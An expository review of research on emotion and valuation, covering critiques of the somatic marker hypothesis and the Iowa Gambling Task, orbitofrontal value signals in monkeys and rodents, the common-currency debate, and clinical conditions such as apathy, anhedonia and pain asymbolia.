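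Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both knowledge and sweating in 32 people. After about 40 cards, most knew enough to choose well, though few understood the payoffs and many thought every deck lost money. Their anticipatory skin conductance responses did not differ between good and bad decks, before or after that point, but the study was small and could have missed a modest difference. Among people who later showed knowledge, sweating after a loss did differ between the decks early on, so bodily reactions may contribute to learning at that stage.

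### What the sweating measures

The bad decks have larger wins and losses as well as worse totals, so people might sweat more before choosing from them because more is at stake. Dunn and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Tomb and others gave the good decks the larger wins and losses. People still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them.

Damasio's group answered that markers can be positive, so sweating might signal a good option in one game and a bad option in the other. But then the player would need some further signal to distinguish good decks from bad ones, and Maia and McClelland point out that the Iowa researchers had not found one in the body.

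In another experiment that Dunn and colleagues review, Crone and others divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players of a similar game. Only the good players sweated more before bad choices, although the moderate players also learned the game. The moderate players may have had some other bodily signal, such as tension in the face, but there is no evidence that they did.

### The order of the cards

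In the original game, players who start with deck B get eight wins and then lose $1,250 on the ninth card. They then have to give up a preference they had good reason to form. Changing a response when its results change is called reversal learning, and people with vmPFC damage often find it difficult.

Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with vmPFC damage then played as well as healthy people. This is the strongest evidence against the usual interpretation of the task. If the patients chose badly because they had no markers for long-term losses, they should have struggled with either card order.

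Maia and McClelland observe that each loss arrives with the card that causes it, which also casts doubt on the idea that the patients care only about immediate prospects. A player who thought only about the next card should still prefer deck C, where the average card gains $25, to deck A, where it loses $25.

Bechara and colleagues replied that people need an emotional "stop" signal to give up a rewarded response, so a somatic marker might make reversal possible. They also said patients leave a bad deck after a loss but return to it sooner than other people. Maia and McClelland doubt that the signal travels through the body. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal learning.

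Trouble with reversal probably doesn't fully explain poor play. Dunn and colleagues mention people with schizophrenia who learned the original game normally but did no better than chance after the researchers switched the good and bad decks. People with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobe can also do badly, and Bechara and colleagues agree that poor working memory could be the reason. A low score therefore doesn't show that someone lacks emotional signals. One patient, R.M.B., played badly despite normal bodily and reported reactions to emotional pictures.

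### Players with less feedback from the body

The most direct test of the body loop is to see how people play when their brains receive less information from their bodies. Dunn and colleagues collected four such studies:

| Players | Result |
|---|---|
| People with spinal cord injuries at the neck | Played as well as healthy people |
| Six people with pure autonomic failure, whose hearts and sweat glands no longer respond normally | Played better than the comparison group |
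| 20 people with damage to nerves outside the brain and spinal cord | Played slightly worse than the comparison group |
| People with implants that stimulate the vagus nerve | Improved during the game with stimulation but not without it; no overall difference |

The result for autonomic failure is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. The patients did better, and although a small sample can hide a deficit, it can't easily explain better performance. Brain scans of another group with the condition showed less tissue in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex, so even the as-if loop may have been impaired. By contrast, the Iowa group had published the nerve-damage result only in conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review.

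Supporters can reply that people with spinal injuries still get feedback from their faces and hormones, that people with autonomic failure still feel their muscles, and that anyone might be using the as-if loop. Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the hypothesis compatible with almost any result. Dunn and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to find someone with no bodily feedback and no as-if loop.

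These studies make it unlikely that good play requires sweating or a racing heart, since people with autonomic failure won more than others.

### Healthy people and deck B

The Iowa researchers treated healthy people as the standard of good choice, but many healthy people choose badly on the task. About 20% of healthy people draw more cards from the bad decks than from the good ones, according to a 2002 study by Bechara and Damasio. Many especially favor deck B, a pattern researchers call the prominent deck B phenomenon.

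*Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* explains that nine out of ten cards in decks B and D give a win with no loss. Someone who dislikes frequent losses may therefore choose B and D, even though B loses money overall. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that the students in the original experiment were also influenced by how often they won or lost, and behaved short-sightedly.

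The usual score hides this because it adds deck B to deck A and deck D to deck C. A player following one simple rule, to avoid frequent losses, would look half sensible and half reckless. If healthy people with normal emotions prefer deck B, their emotions either fail to mark it as bad or mark it as good. A marker based on how each card felt could easily mark the deck as good, since nine of every ten cards feel like a win.

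### Differences between people and changes within a person

*Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models* (Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin, 2025) describes two 2019 meta-analyses by Simonovic and colleagues. In these, people with larger anticipatory SCRs played better, with a small to moderate effect. People also had larger anticipatory SCRs before choosing from the risky decks, A and B.

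These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true. Suppose Ruth and her colleague Tom each draw 100 cards:

| | Risky choices | SCR before a risky choice | SCR before a safe choice | Average SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Tom | 60 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

Ruth sweats more than Tom on average and makes fewer risky choices, but this doesn't show that sweating steers people away from risky decks. Both of them sweat more before a risky choice than before a safe one. Ruth may be paying more attention, which would make her sweat more and also help her learn.

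The somatic marker hypothesis predicts that, within a person, the signal before a choice affects that choice. Differences between people can't establish this, and inferring it from them is called the ecological fallacy. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues argue that many studies of the task committed this fallacy by averaging each person's 100 responses.

They reanalysed 4,900 choices by 49 people with a model that separates the two effects:

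log odds of a risky choice = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × trial + *b*₂ × person's average SCR + *b*₃ × (current SCR − person's average) + *b*₄ × trial × (current SCR − person's average)

Here *b*₂ measures differences between people, *b*₃ measures changes within a person at the start of the game, and *b*₄ measures how the within-person effect changes as the game goes on. When someone's SCR was one standard deviation above their own average, their odds of a risky choice were 14% higher, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 53%. The effect appeared mainly in the first 30 cards. By the last card, an SCR this high was associated with about 5% lower odds in the model, but neither the change over the game (p = 0.07) nor the difference between people was statistically significant.

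The 14% effect is the opposite of what a simple warning would produce, since people were more likely to take the risk when they sweated more than usual. Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues suggest that sweating may begin as a sign of risk and only later help people avoid it. This explanation fits the somatic marker hypothesis, but the hypothesis would also fit the opposite result, in which sweating kept people away from risky decks from the start. The 14% effect also fits a much simpler explanation, that people decide to gamble and then get excited.

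The evidence for the effect is also weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 28% increase in the odds, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Wright and Rakow's 2023 study, *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, used a different game in which the payoffs changed over time, and several tests of skin conductance failed to support the hypothesis.

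### The version that survives

There is little evidence that unconscious bodily signals guide people before they know which decks are good, and even less that good choices require feedback from the body, because people with autonomic failure did so well on the task.

A weaker version of the hypothesis remains plausible, in which people learn to associate options with good and bad outcomes, and an emotional signal, conscious or not, can help them act on what they know. This would explain why some patients could name the bad decks but still drew from them, although a problem with reversal learning could also explain it.

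The weaker version is hard to tell apart from theories that don't mention emotion. A signal in the as-if loop may involve no bodily change and no feeling. If it only marks one option as better than another, a researcher could just as well call it a value signal. To show that it is a somatic marker, researchers would need to find activity that represents a bodily state and test whether changing that activity changes choices.

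Even if such markers exist, they don't always improve decisions. In 2005 Baba Shiv and others had people play an investment game, and those with vmPFC damage did better than healthy people. Past wins and losses had less effect on the decisions of those with damage.

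## Recordings and scans of subjective value

Neuroscientists have looked for value signals directly by recording from monkeys' neurons and scanning people's brains as they made choices. A value signal could explain how someone ranks options without implying that they feel anything.

### The price of one juice in drops of another

A monkey can't report how much it wants a drink, so researchers infer this from what it will give up. In a typical experiment, it chooses a few hundred times between some amount of juice A, which it prefers, and some amount of juice B. Suppose two monkeys choose between one drop of A and various amounts of B:

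| Drops of B on offer | First monkey chooses B | Second monkey chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 19% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 89% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 85% |

When offered one drop of A or four drops of B, both monkeys choose B half the time. At this indifference point, the two offers have equal subjective value, so one drop of A is worth four drops of B. The second monkey chooses less consistently than the first.

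Researchers find the indifference point by fitting a curve to the choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used this one, with an extra term for the order of the offers:

Probability of choosing B = Φ[*a*₀ + *a*₁ × ln(drops of B ÷ drops of A)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 50%. The monkey is therefore indifferent when the expression in brackets equals 0, which happens when the ratio of B to A is exp(−*a*₀ ÷ *a*₁). For the first monkey, *a*₀ is −4.16 and *a*₁ is 3, so the ratio is exp(1.39), or about 4. For the second, *a*₀ is −2.08 and *a*₁ is 1.5, which gives the same ratio. The higher *a*₁ is, the more consistent the choices are.

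Padoa Schioppa's *Choices, Values and Neurons* (2010) shows a session in which a monkey valued one unit of juice A as much as 4.1 units of juice B. This exchange rate varies between monkeys, juices and sessions. Because it is only a ratio, a monkey that loves both juices could have the same rate as one that barely tolerates them.

### Neurons that follow value

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported recordings from the OFC of monkeys making such choices. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three types of neuron they found. Suppose the first monkey takes six drops of B and turns down one drop of A:

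- Offer value cells respond to the value of one particular juice. A cell for juice A would respond to the single drop of A, even though the monkey rejects it.
- Chosen value cells respond to the value of whatever the monkey takes. Six drops of B would have about the same effect as one and a half drops of A.
- Taste cells respond to which juice the monkey takes, whatever the amount.

The activity did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared or where the monkey had to look to get it, so these neurons seem to represent the value of juices, not of movements.

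Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found that cells for one juice respond in the same way whatever the alternative is. This could help explain why preferences are usually transitive. If each juice has the same value in every comparison, a monkey that always chooses the juice it values more can't choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

However, the neurons adjust to the range of amounts on offer. Suppose a neuron can fire up to 20 times a second. If offers of juice B go up to four drops, each drop adds five spikes a second, but if they go up to ten drops, each adds only two. Ten spikes a second would then mean two drops with the first range and five with the second. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range doesn't change monkeys' preferences, so a later step in the circuit must correct for the adjustment.

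### Scans and the case for a common currency

Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 fMRI studies, with 3,857 participants in total, to separate value from arousal. A brain region that tracks value should be most active for a large gain and least active for a large loss, while one that tracks arousal or importance should be active for both. Researchers can't distinguish these patterns in an experiment that offers only rewards.

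The vmPFC fitted the value pattern. Of the 200 studies that found activity rising with value somewhere in the brain, 56% found it in the vmPFC. Of the 77 that found activity falling as value rose, only 16% found it there. The front of the lower striatum also fitted the value pattern, whereas the front of the insula showed both rising and falling activity, as a region that tracks arousal would. The vmPFC and lower striatum responded both when people decided and when they received the outcome, and to money as well as rewards such as food and drink.

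In 2012 Levy and Glimcher used similar evidence to argue that the brain has a common currency. They found that studies of different rewards reported activity in overlapping parts of the vmPFC and nearby areas. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes an experiment in which activity in one part of the vmPFC tracked how much people would pay for snacks, trinkets and money.

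A theoretical argument for the common currency is that without it the brain would have to store too many trade-offs, one for each pair of goods. Ten goods form 45 pairs but need only ten values on a common scale. If one good changed, as when a food goes off, a brain with a common scale could update one value instead of nine trade-offs.

Overlapping activity in a scan is weak evidence that the brain values different goods on a single scale, because separate neurons for food and money could lie side by side. *Informatic parcellation of the network involved in the computation of subjective value* (2013) found that concrete rewards tended to activate the back of the vmPFC and abstract ones the front. Better evidence comes from studies cited by Sripada, in which activity in the vmPFC and lower striatum predicted how people would trade one kind of good for another.

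Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, note that earlier studies used tasks and stimuli that differed in how pleasant they were, which may have made it harder to identify the brain regions that track value. They therefore included only studies that used a particular type of auction. Each participant states the most they would pay for an item, and a random draw then sets the price. Participants buy the item only if the price is no higher than their bid, so they do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Across 24 such studies with 731 participants, they found that activity rose with value in the lower striatum and in outer parts of the right frontal lobe.

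### Stimulating and switching off the orbitofrontal cortex

Researchers have also changed activity in the OFC to see whether choices change. Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices* describes an experiment in which a low electric current seemed to make both options more attractive to monkeys, but one more than the other, so they chose that one more often.

Neurons adjust to the range of offers, which explains this bias. In the example above, two extra spikes a second would be worth 0.4 of a drop if offers went up to four drops, but a whole drop if they went up to ten. Stimulation should therefore favour the juice with the wider range, so the researchers could predict the bias. This is strong evidence that the value signals influence choices. A higher current, applied while a monkey was looking at one option, instead made the monkey more likely to choose the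 other.

Ballesta and colleagues then used an even weaker current. When they applied it during the second of two offers, the monkeys' exchange rate stayed the same but their choices became less consistent, like those of the second monkey in the table. The current didn't have this effect during the first offer, when the monkeys had no other offer to compare. The current also didn't slow their responses or cause more errors, so they had probably not lost interest in the task. Ballesta and colleagues concluded that the OFC helps to compare values as well as represent them.

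Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between flavours of food pellet, such as bacon and banana, by touching a screen. They used light to switch off the middle part of the OFC during choices. On average, the rats were indifferent between one pellet of one flavour and 1.65 of the other, with or without the light, and they chose just as consistently. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a shift of about 10%. Switching off the same region did disrupt the rats' behaviour in another task, so the method was working. The same laboratory had earlier found that switching off the outer part of the OFC did not affect choices either.

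Yet when Kuwabara and colleagues switched off part of the OFC in mice, choices became erratic. According to Ballesta and colleagues, the mice fell back on simple routines, such as always licking on the same side. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) found that rats needed both part of the OFC and a connected part of the striatum to make economic decisions. The studies differed in their tasks and in the exact regions they switched off, and nobody knows which difference matters. Gardner and colleagues suggest that several overlapping circuits support economic choice, so that an animal can manage without one of them.

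Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also review experiments on monkeys with damage to the central OFC. These monkeys keep their basic food preferences, but after eating one food until they are full, they are much less inclined than healthy monkeys to switch to another.

### Choosing without a value signal

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv argue that people and animals may usually choose without representing value. They accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, but doubt that it normally does.

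Hayden and Niv first object that researchers calculate value from choices, so anything that affects choices will correlate with it, including attention and how vigorously an animal acts. Most neurons in the OFC show no relation to value. Of the rest, some become more active as value rises and others less active. Hayden and Niv suggest that these neurons may represent which option is present rather than how good it is. They propose testing this by showing two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together for the first time. If the neurons represent amounts of value, their activity should be the same as for one offer of 0.10 ml. As of 2021, the two knew of nobody who had tried this.

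The stimulation experiments are the best evidence against this objection. If the neurons represented only which juice was present, the range of amounts would probably not predict which juice the monkeys came to favour.

Hayden and Niv also point out that people can choose well by using shortcuts. For example, Ruth could compare the ward and the school on pay alone, and consider hours only if the pay was similar. She would never work out what either job was worth overall. A swarm of bees chooses a nest similarly. Each scout checks only three or four of about 20 features, and scouts for different sites then compete to recruit more scouts. Their signals correlate with a site's value even though no bee has calculated it.

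An agent can also learn by trial and error without estimating the value of each action. A policy-gradient algorithm stores only how likely it is to take each action. Sripada gives the example of a rock, paper, scissors player who starts by choosing rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. After a win, the algorithm makes the winning move slightly more likely, and after a loss it makes the losing move less likely. A good opponent will exploit a player who chooses rock too often, so the best policy is to play each move a third of the time. Once the player has learned this policy, the three probabilities would be the same for a prize of £1 or £1,000, so they don't show what a win is worth.

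In Hayden and Niv's example, four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A related algorithm may end up always choosing the third. Its stored weights might then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, which don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people seemed to learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they then had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair, although it could only lose them money and the other could win some. They had apparently learned which option to pick in each pair, not how much each option was worth. But people who judged each option against the average for its pair would make the same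 mistake, so the experiment doesn't rule out value signals.

### A currency for learning

Sripada replies that policy-gradient algorithms do use a common currency, but when learning rather than when choosing. To adjust its probabilities, such an algorithm needs a number for how well things went. If an action brings both food and danger, that number has to combine them. Once the algorithm has learned a good policy, it can act without using the number, which makes it faster.

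Sripada is right about the algorithms, but Hayden and Niv had already accepted that learning of this kind assumes rewards on a common scale. They mainly disputed the claim that the OFC represents the value of each option during a choice, and a common scale used only in learning doesn't support that claim.

Sripada also concedes that people who use shortcuts don't choose directly by value. But they have to decide which shortcut to use, and Sripada thinks they learn what each one is worth by weighing its accuracy against the time and effort it takes. In one set of experiments, people put more effort into planning when the rewards were larger, but only if planning made them more accurate. This fits Sripada's account better than a rule of trying harder for more money.

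These additions make the common currency theory harder to refute, because a choice made without any value signal for the options could still fit it. Sripada answers that the theory depends on specific mechanisms that researchers can test, but admits that the evidence for them is not yet decisive.

The distinction between learning and choosing matters for the claim that stable choice depends on emotion. If the reward signal in learning were affective, people might need affect to acquire their preferences but not to keep them.

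### Options that share no scale

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, doubt that a universal scale of value exists. In their example, a university chooses between two candidates for a job. One has an h-index of 62, meaning 62 papers with at least 62 citations each, and students rate their teaching 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university can say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown think there is no further quantity, such as "academic quality", by which to judge whether a 22-point lead in h-index outweighs a three-point lead in teaching.

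They call research and teaching "covering values", which are standards that allow comparison for a particular purpose. Without a scale that includes both, the university has to pick one standard or rely on rankings. But rankings can lead to circular preferences. Suppose Ruth ranks three jobs on three standards and prefers whichever job wins on more of them:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
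| Pay | Agency | Ward | School |
| Hours | School | Agency | Ward |
| Helping patients | Ward | School | Agency |

The ward beats the school on pay and patients, the school beats the agency on hours and patients, and the agency beats the ward on pay and hours. Ruth's preferences are now circular, which makes her vulnerable to the money pump, although nothing is wrong with her brain or her emotions.

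Walasek and Brown think this helps explain why people's preferences change with the other options available. Suppose half of employers choose candidate A, who has a better personality, and half choose B, who works harder. If a third candidate very similar to A applies, A's share falls to about a quarter, while B still gets about half. If each employer traded off personality and hard work at a fixed rate, B should lose only the employers who prefer the new candidate to B, and few employers who preferred B to A should do so.

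Sripada thinks a common currency can produce this result. An employer's attention moves between personality and hard work, and evidence for each candidate builds up until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. When the employer thinks about personality, A and the new candidate split the advantage, but when the employer thinks about hard work, B gets all of it. This explains the pattern well, but it doesn't show that the two qualities share a scale before the employer starts comparing them. Brain scans don't settle this either, because the same part of the vmPFC could represent research value in one choice and teaching value in another.

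### Whether a value signal is an affective state

Sripada leaves open the separate question of whether a value signal is also pleasant or unpleasant. Hayden and Niv discuss only wanting things, not liking them.

The vmPFC signal resembles valence in one respect, since it is higher for good outcomes than for bad ones, while activity in the insula looks more like arousal. If the vmPFC signal also guides learning and choice, one could reasonably say it has functional valence, which would make it affective in a thin sense. Part of the signal may also come from bodily reactions. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai warn that researchers may confuse value with such reactions in the part of the OFC nearest the midline, where human brain scans often show value signals.

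A better test would use choices in which value and pleasure diverge. Ruth might pay £80 to see a dentist tomorrow and only £10 for a cinema ticket, although she would enjoy the film far more. If activity in her vmPFC followed the prices, it would represent how much she is willing to pay and not the pleasure she expects. Even then, she might be paying for relief from toothache, so researchers would have to ask about that feeling too.

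## Clinical loss of pleasure, drive or awareness of feeling

Healthy people mostly pursue what they enjoy and think worthwhile, so their behaviour rarely shows whether they could do one of these things without the others. Some illnesses and brain injuries separate them. Five conditions are especially relevant to values:

- Anhedonia is a marked loss of interest or pleasure in most activities.
- Apathy is a loss of self-started, purposeful behaviour.
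- Abulia is a severe loss of initiative, in which people also lose interest in their surroundings and show little spontaneous emotion.
- Alexithymia is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions.
- Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which people feel pain but don't seem to mind it.

Up to 90% of people with major depression may have anhedonia, a loss of interest or pleasure, according to Pillny, Renz and colleagues (2026) in *Effort-Based Decision Making in Psychopathology*. A person can lose one without the other. For example, someone may enjoy a sport as much as ever and still find it hard to get up and play.

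### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson believed this too, until experiments on rats changed their minds.

Rats can't rate their food, but like human infants, they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the striatum. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ordinary rats did. After training that turned them against the taste, they gaped at it instead, so they could still learn to dislike something. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed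 no more sign of liking it.

Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want rewards but not how much they like them. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they are apathetic about them.

Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is needed for wanting but not for liking. They use "wanting" to mean the pull of a reward, or of something that reminds a person of it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge distinguishes this pull from a considered desire, such as the wish to find a better job. The two usually coincide, but a person with an addiction may sincerely want to quit and still feel pulled towards the drug.

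People can even be drawn to a drug without noticing the attraction. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and said that both were worthless, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more often than the other.

Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are so separate. In his theory, the same genes that make sweetness a goal also make it pleasant to receive, so each reward had to be specified only once. That is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together in a healthy animal, but it doesn't explain the dopamine-depleted rats. A better reason for caution is that lip-licking shows only functional valence, meaning that the rats reacted to sugar as something good, but nobody knows whether they enjoyed it.

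If Berridge and Robinson are right, the claim that choice depends on affect is too vague to test, because an animal can lose the drive to get food while still reacting normally to its taste.

### Depression and the price of effort

*A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* (Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which depressed people's pleasure in the moment was fairly well preserved, although the word "anhedonia" suggests otherwise. Researchers have therefore looked at what depressed people will do to get a reward.

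*Worth the 'EEfRT'?* (Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues, 2009) introduced the best-known test. On each trial, people choose between two button-pressing tasks. The easy one takes 30 presses with the index finger in 7 seconds and can win $1.00. The hard one takes 100 presses with the little finger of the weaker hand in 21 seconds and can win between $1.24 and $4.30. Before choosing, people see the prize for the hard task and the chance that a completed task will pay. That chance is the same for both tasks, and is 12%, 50% or 88%.

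Suppose the hard task offers $4.00 and the chance is 50%. The hard task is then worth $2.00 on average and the easy one $0.50. What Ruth should choose depends on how much she minds pressing the button:

Net value = chance of winning × prize − cost per press × number of presses

| | Hard task | Easy task | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each press costs her 1 cent | $2.00 − $1.00 = $1.00 | $0.50 − $0.30 = $0.20 | Hard |
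| Each press costs her 3 cents | $2.00 − $3.00 = −$1.00 | $0.50 − $0.90 = −$0.40 | Easy |
| Each press costs 1 cent, but money matters only 40% as much to her | $0.80 − $1.00 = −$0.20 | $0.20 − $0.30 = −$0.10 | Easy |

Ruth chooses sensibly in every row, so her choice of the easy task is not a sign of confused preferences. That choice also doesn't show whether she minds effort more or cares less about money.

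Treadway and colleagues tested 61 non-patients, mostly students. For every 10 extra points on an anhedonia questionnaire, the odds of choosing the hard task were about 14% lower. When the prize was above $3.50 and the chance of winning was 50%, the odds were about 42% lower. Treadway and others later found that people with depression also chose the hard task less often and were less affected by the size of the prize and the chance of winning.

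Pillny and colleagues combined 68 studies of effort and reward, with 3,697 participants. On average, people with major depression made less effort than healthy people, by 0.28 of a standard deviation. The difference was 0.39 in bipolar disorder and 0.40 in schizophrenia and related disorders. These differences are modest. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with depression would make less effort than a randomly chosen healthy person about 58% of the time.

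Valton and colleagues used a task that can separate effort from reward. People saw a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples and decided whether to squeeze a handle to win them. The squeeze took 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their own maximum strength. In outline, the best of 70 models of their choices was:

Willingness to accept = *K* + *R* × apples − cost of effort

*R* is how much each apple matters, and each increase in effort reduces an offer's appeal by more than the last. *K* is a general tendency to accept, whatever the offer. The study included 41 people with depression, 46 who had recovered from it and 93 who had never had it, none of them on medication. Those with current or past depression accepted fewer offers and had a lower *K*, but they were about as attracted by extra apples and deterred by extra effort as people who had never had depression.

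This result suggests that depressed people rank offers normally but are less willing to accept any of them. The evidence is inconclusive because the currently depressed group differed clearly only from healthy relatives of depressed people, not from healthy people without a family history. *Examining effects of effort and reward magnitude on effort-cost decision-making* (2026) gave the same task to 32 people with current or past depression and 30 healthy people, and attributed the reduced effort to both reward and effort. *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia* reports that healthy young people with signs of anhedonia were poor at combining the two.

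People with schizophrenia make less orderly choices. Pillny and colleagues describe an analysis of 150 patients in which 71% did not adjust their effort systematically to the prize and the odds. These patients tended to have more trouble with memory and thinking. Among patients who did choose systematically, those who were more averse to effort were less motivated in daily life. Disorderly choices therefore seem more closely linked to impaired thinking than to lost drive, which is evidence against the idea that people need normal motivation to rank options consistently.

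### Apathy without depression

People can be apathetic without being sad. Apathy affects up to 70% of people with Parkinson's disease, according to *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy*, and doesn't seem to be just a reaction to their physical problems.

The neurologist Masud Husain and colleagues gave the apple task to people with Parkinson's disease. The patients were less willing than healthy people to make an effort for small rewards, especially if they were very apathetic. Dopamine drugs made patients more willing to take on hard tasks for large rewards. Their apathy therefore looks like a higher threshold for acting rather than indifference to everything.

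The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* reports that more apathetic older adults gave more weight to effort when choosing between everyday activities. Depressive symptoms and impulsivity did not explain the result. If Ruth became apathetic, she might start to prefer television to visiting a friend. Her ranking would change but could be just as consistent as before.

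### Patients who act when someone prompts them

Damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum and the globus pallidus, can cause a more extreme condition. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes it as loss of psychic self-activation. Patients hardly move or speak on their own and report that their minds are empty, but a request from someone else temporarily restores their activity. If Ruth had this condition, she might sit beside a cup of tea until it went cold, but drink it if a friend told her to.

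Some patients with milder problems have goals but lack the drive to pursue them. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* notes that they often know what they want to do, and talk about it, but can't get started. It is harder to say whether patients with an empty mind still judge anything worthwhile when no one is prompting them.

The best-studied case is KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes him as previously outgoing. After the strokes he lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but when he moved flat he left his sound system in pieces because he "couldn't be bothered". His intelligence was normal, his limbs worked properly and he wasn't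 depressed.

Adam and colleagues tested KD with a set of traffic lights on a screen. When the light turned green, he had to look at a target as fast as possible:

Reward in pence = 150 × e^(−*t* ÷ 100)

Here *t* is the time in milliseconds between the green light and the eye movement. A person who waits for green takes about 280 milliseconds and earns 9p. A person who guesses when the light will change, and looks 63 milliseconds after it does, earns 80p. Looking too soon costs 10p. Healthy people looked early or guessed in 42% of trials, but KD did so in 8%.

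In another task, only targets on one side paid money. Healthy people looked at the paying side 13 milliseconds faster than the other side, but KD was equally fast on both. The table shows how this changed with two drugs: levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

| KD's treatment | Paying side | Other side | Advantage for the paying side |
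|---|---|---|---|
| None | 235 ms | 236 ms | 1 ms |
| One hour after a single dose of levodopa | 211 ms | 238 ms | 27 ms |
| Ropinirole | 183 ms | 208 ms | 25 ms |

KD took no medication for four weeks between the two drugs, and the advantage stopped being significant. On ropinirole he talked more freely, took an interest in events and found a job. His score for lack of initiative and interest fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, within the normal range. In the traffic-light game he earned as much as the best healthy participant.

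The effect disappeared without medication, which is good evidence that the drugs, and not just practice, restored his sensitivity to reward. But the study had only one patient and no placebo comparison. The tests also measured how fast he moved for money, not how much he enjoyed it, so they can't show whether he had lost only wanting or also liking.

### Alexithymia

Researchers usually measure alexithymia with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a questionnaire with 20 statements. *Links between facets of alexithymia, self-rated interoception, and social perception* gives examples such as "It is difficult for me to find the right words for my feelings". Other statements concern trouble identifying feelings and a habit of attending to outside events rather than inner experience. People rate each statement from 1 to 5, so totals run from 20 to 100. *Aggression, Alexithymia and Sense of Coherence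 in a Sample of Schizophrenic Outpatients* gives the usual cut-offs, with 61 or more indicating alexithymia and 51 to 60 counting as borderline.

These cut-offs are less meaningful than they look. Someone who gave the middle answer to every statement would score 60, one point short of alexithymia. The questionnaire also relies on people to report their feelings accurately, which is what people with alexithymia have trouble doing. A person with an undiagnosed illness might agree that they have physical sensations that puzzle doctors, which would raise their score for a reason unrelated to emotion.

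Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of decision making under ambiguity in alexithymia*, compared 42 people with high alexithymia scores to 44 with low scores. The high scorers did worse on the Iowa Gambling Task, where the odds are unknown, but no worse on a dice game with known odds.

This fits the idea that people rely on their feelings when they can't calculate. However, people can do badly on the Iowa task for other reasons, and the two groups may have differed in more than alexithymia. Even if alexithymia causes worse choices, the result would apply to people who have trouble recognising their emotions, not people who have none.

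### Pain asymbolia

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. She could tell sharp objects from dull ones all over her body, but she never tried to get away. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases since then.

The largest modern group is six patients whom Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. The patients recognised pain but didn't pull away from it, and some reacted inappropriately. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, they also ignored threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, and this didn't worry them.

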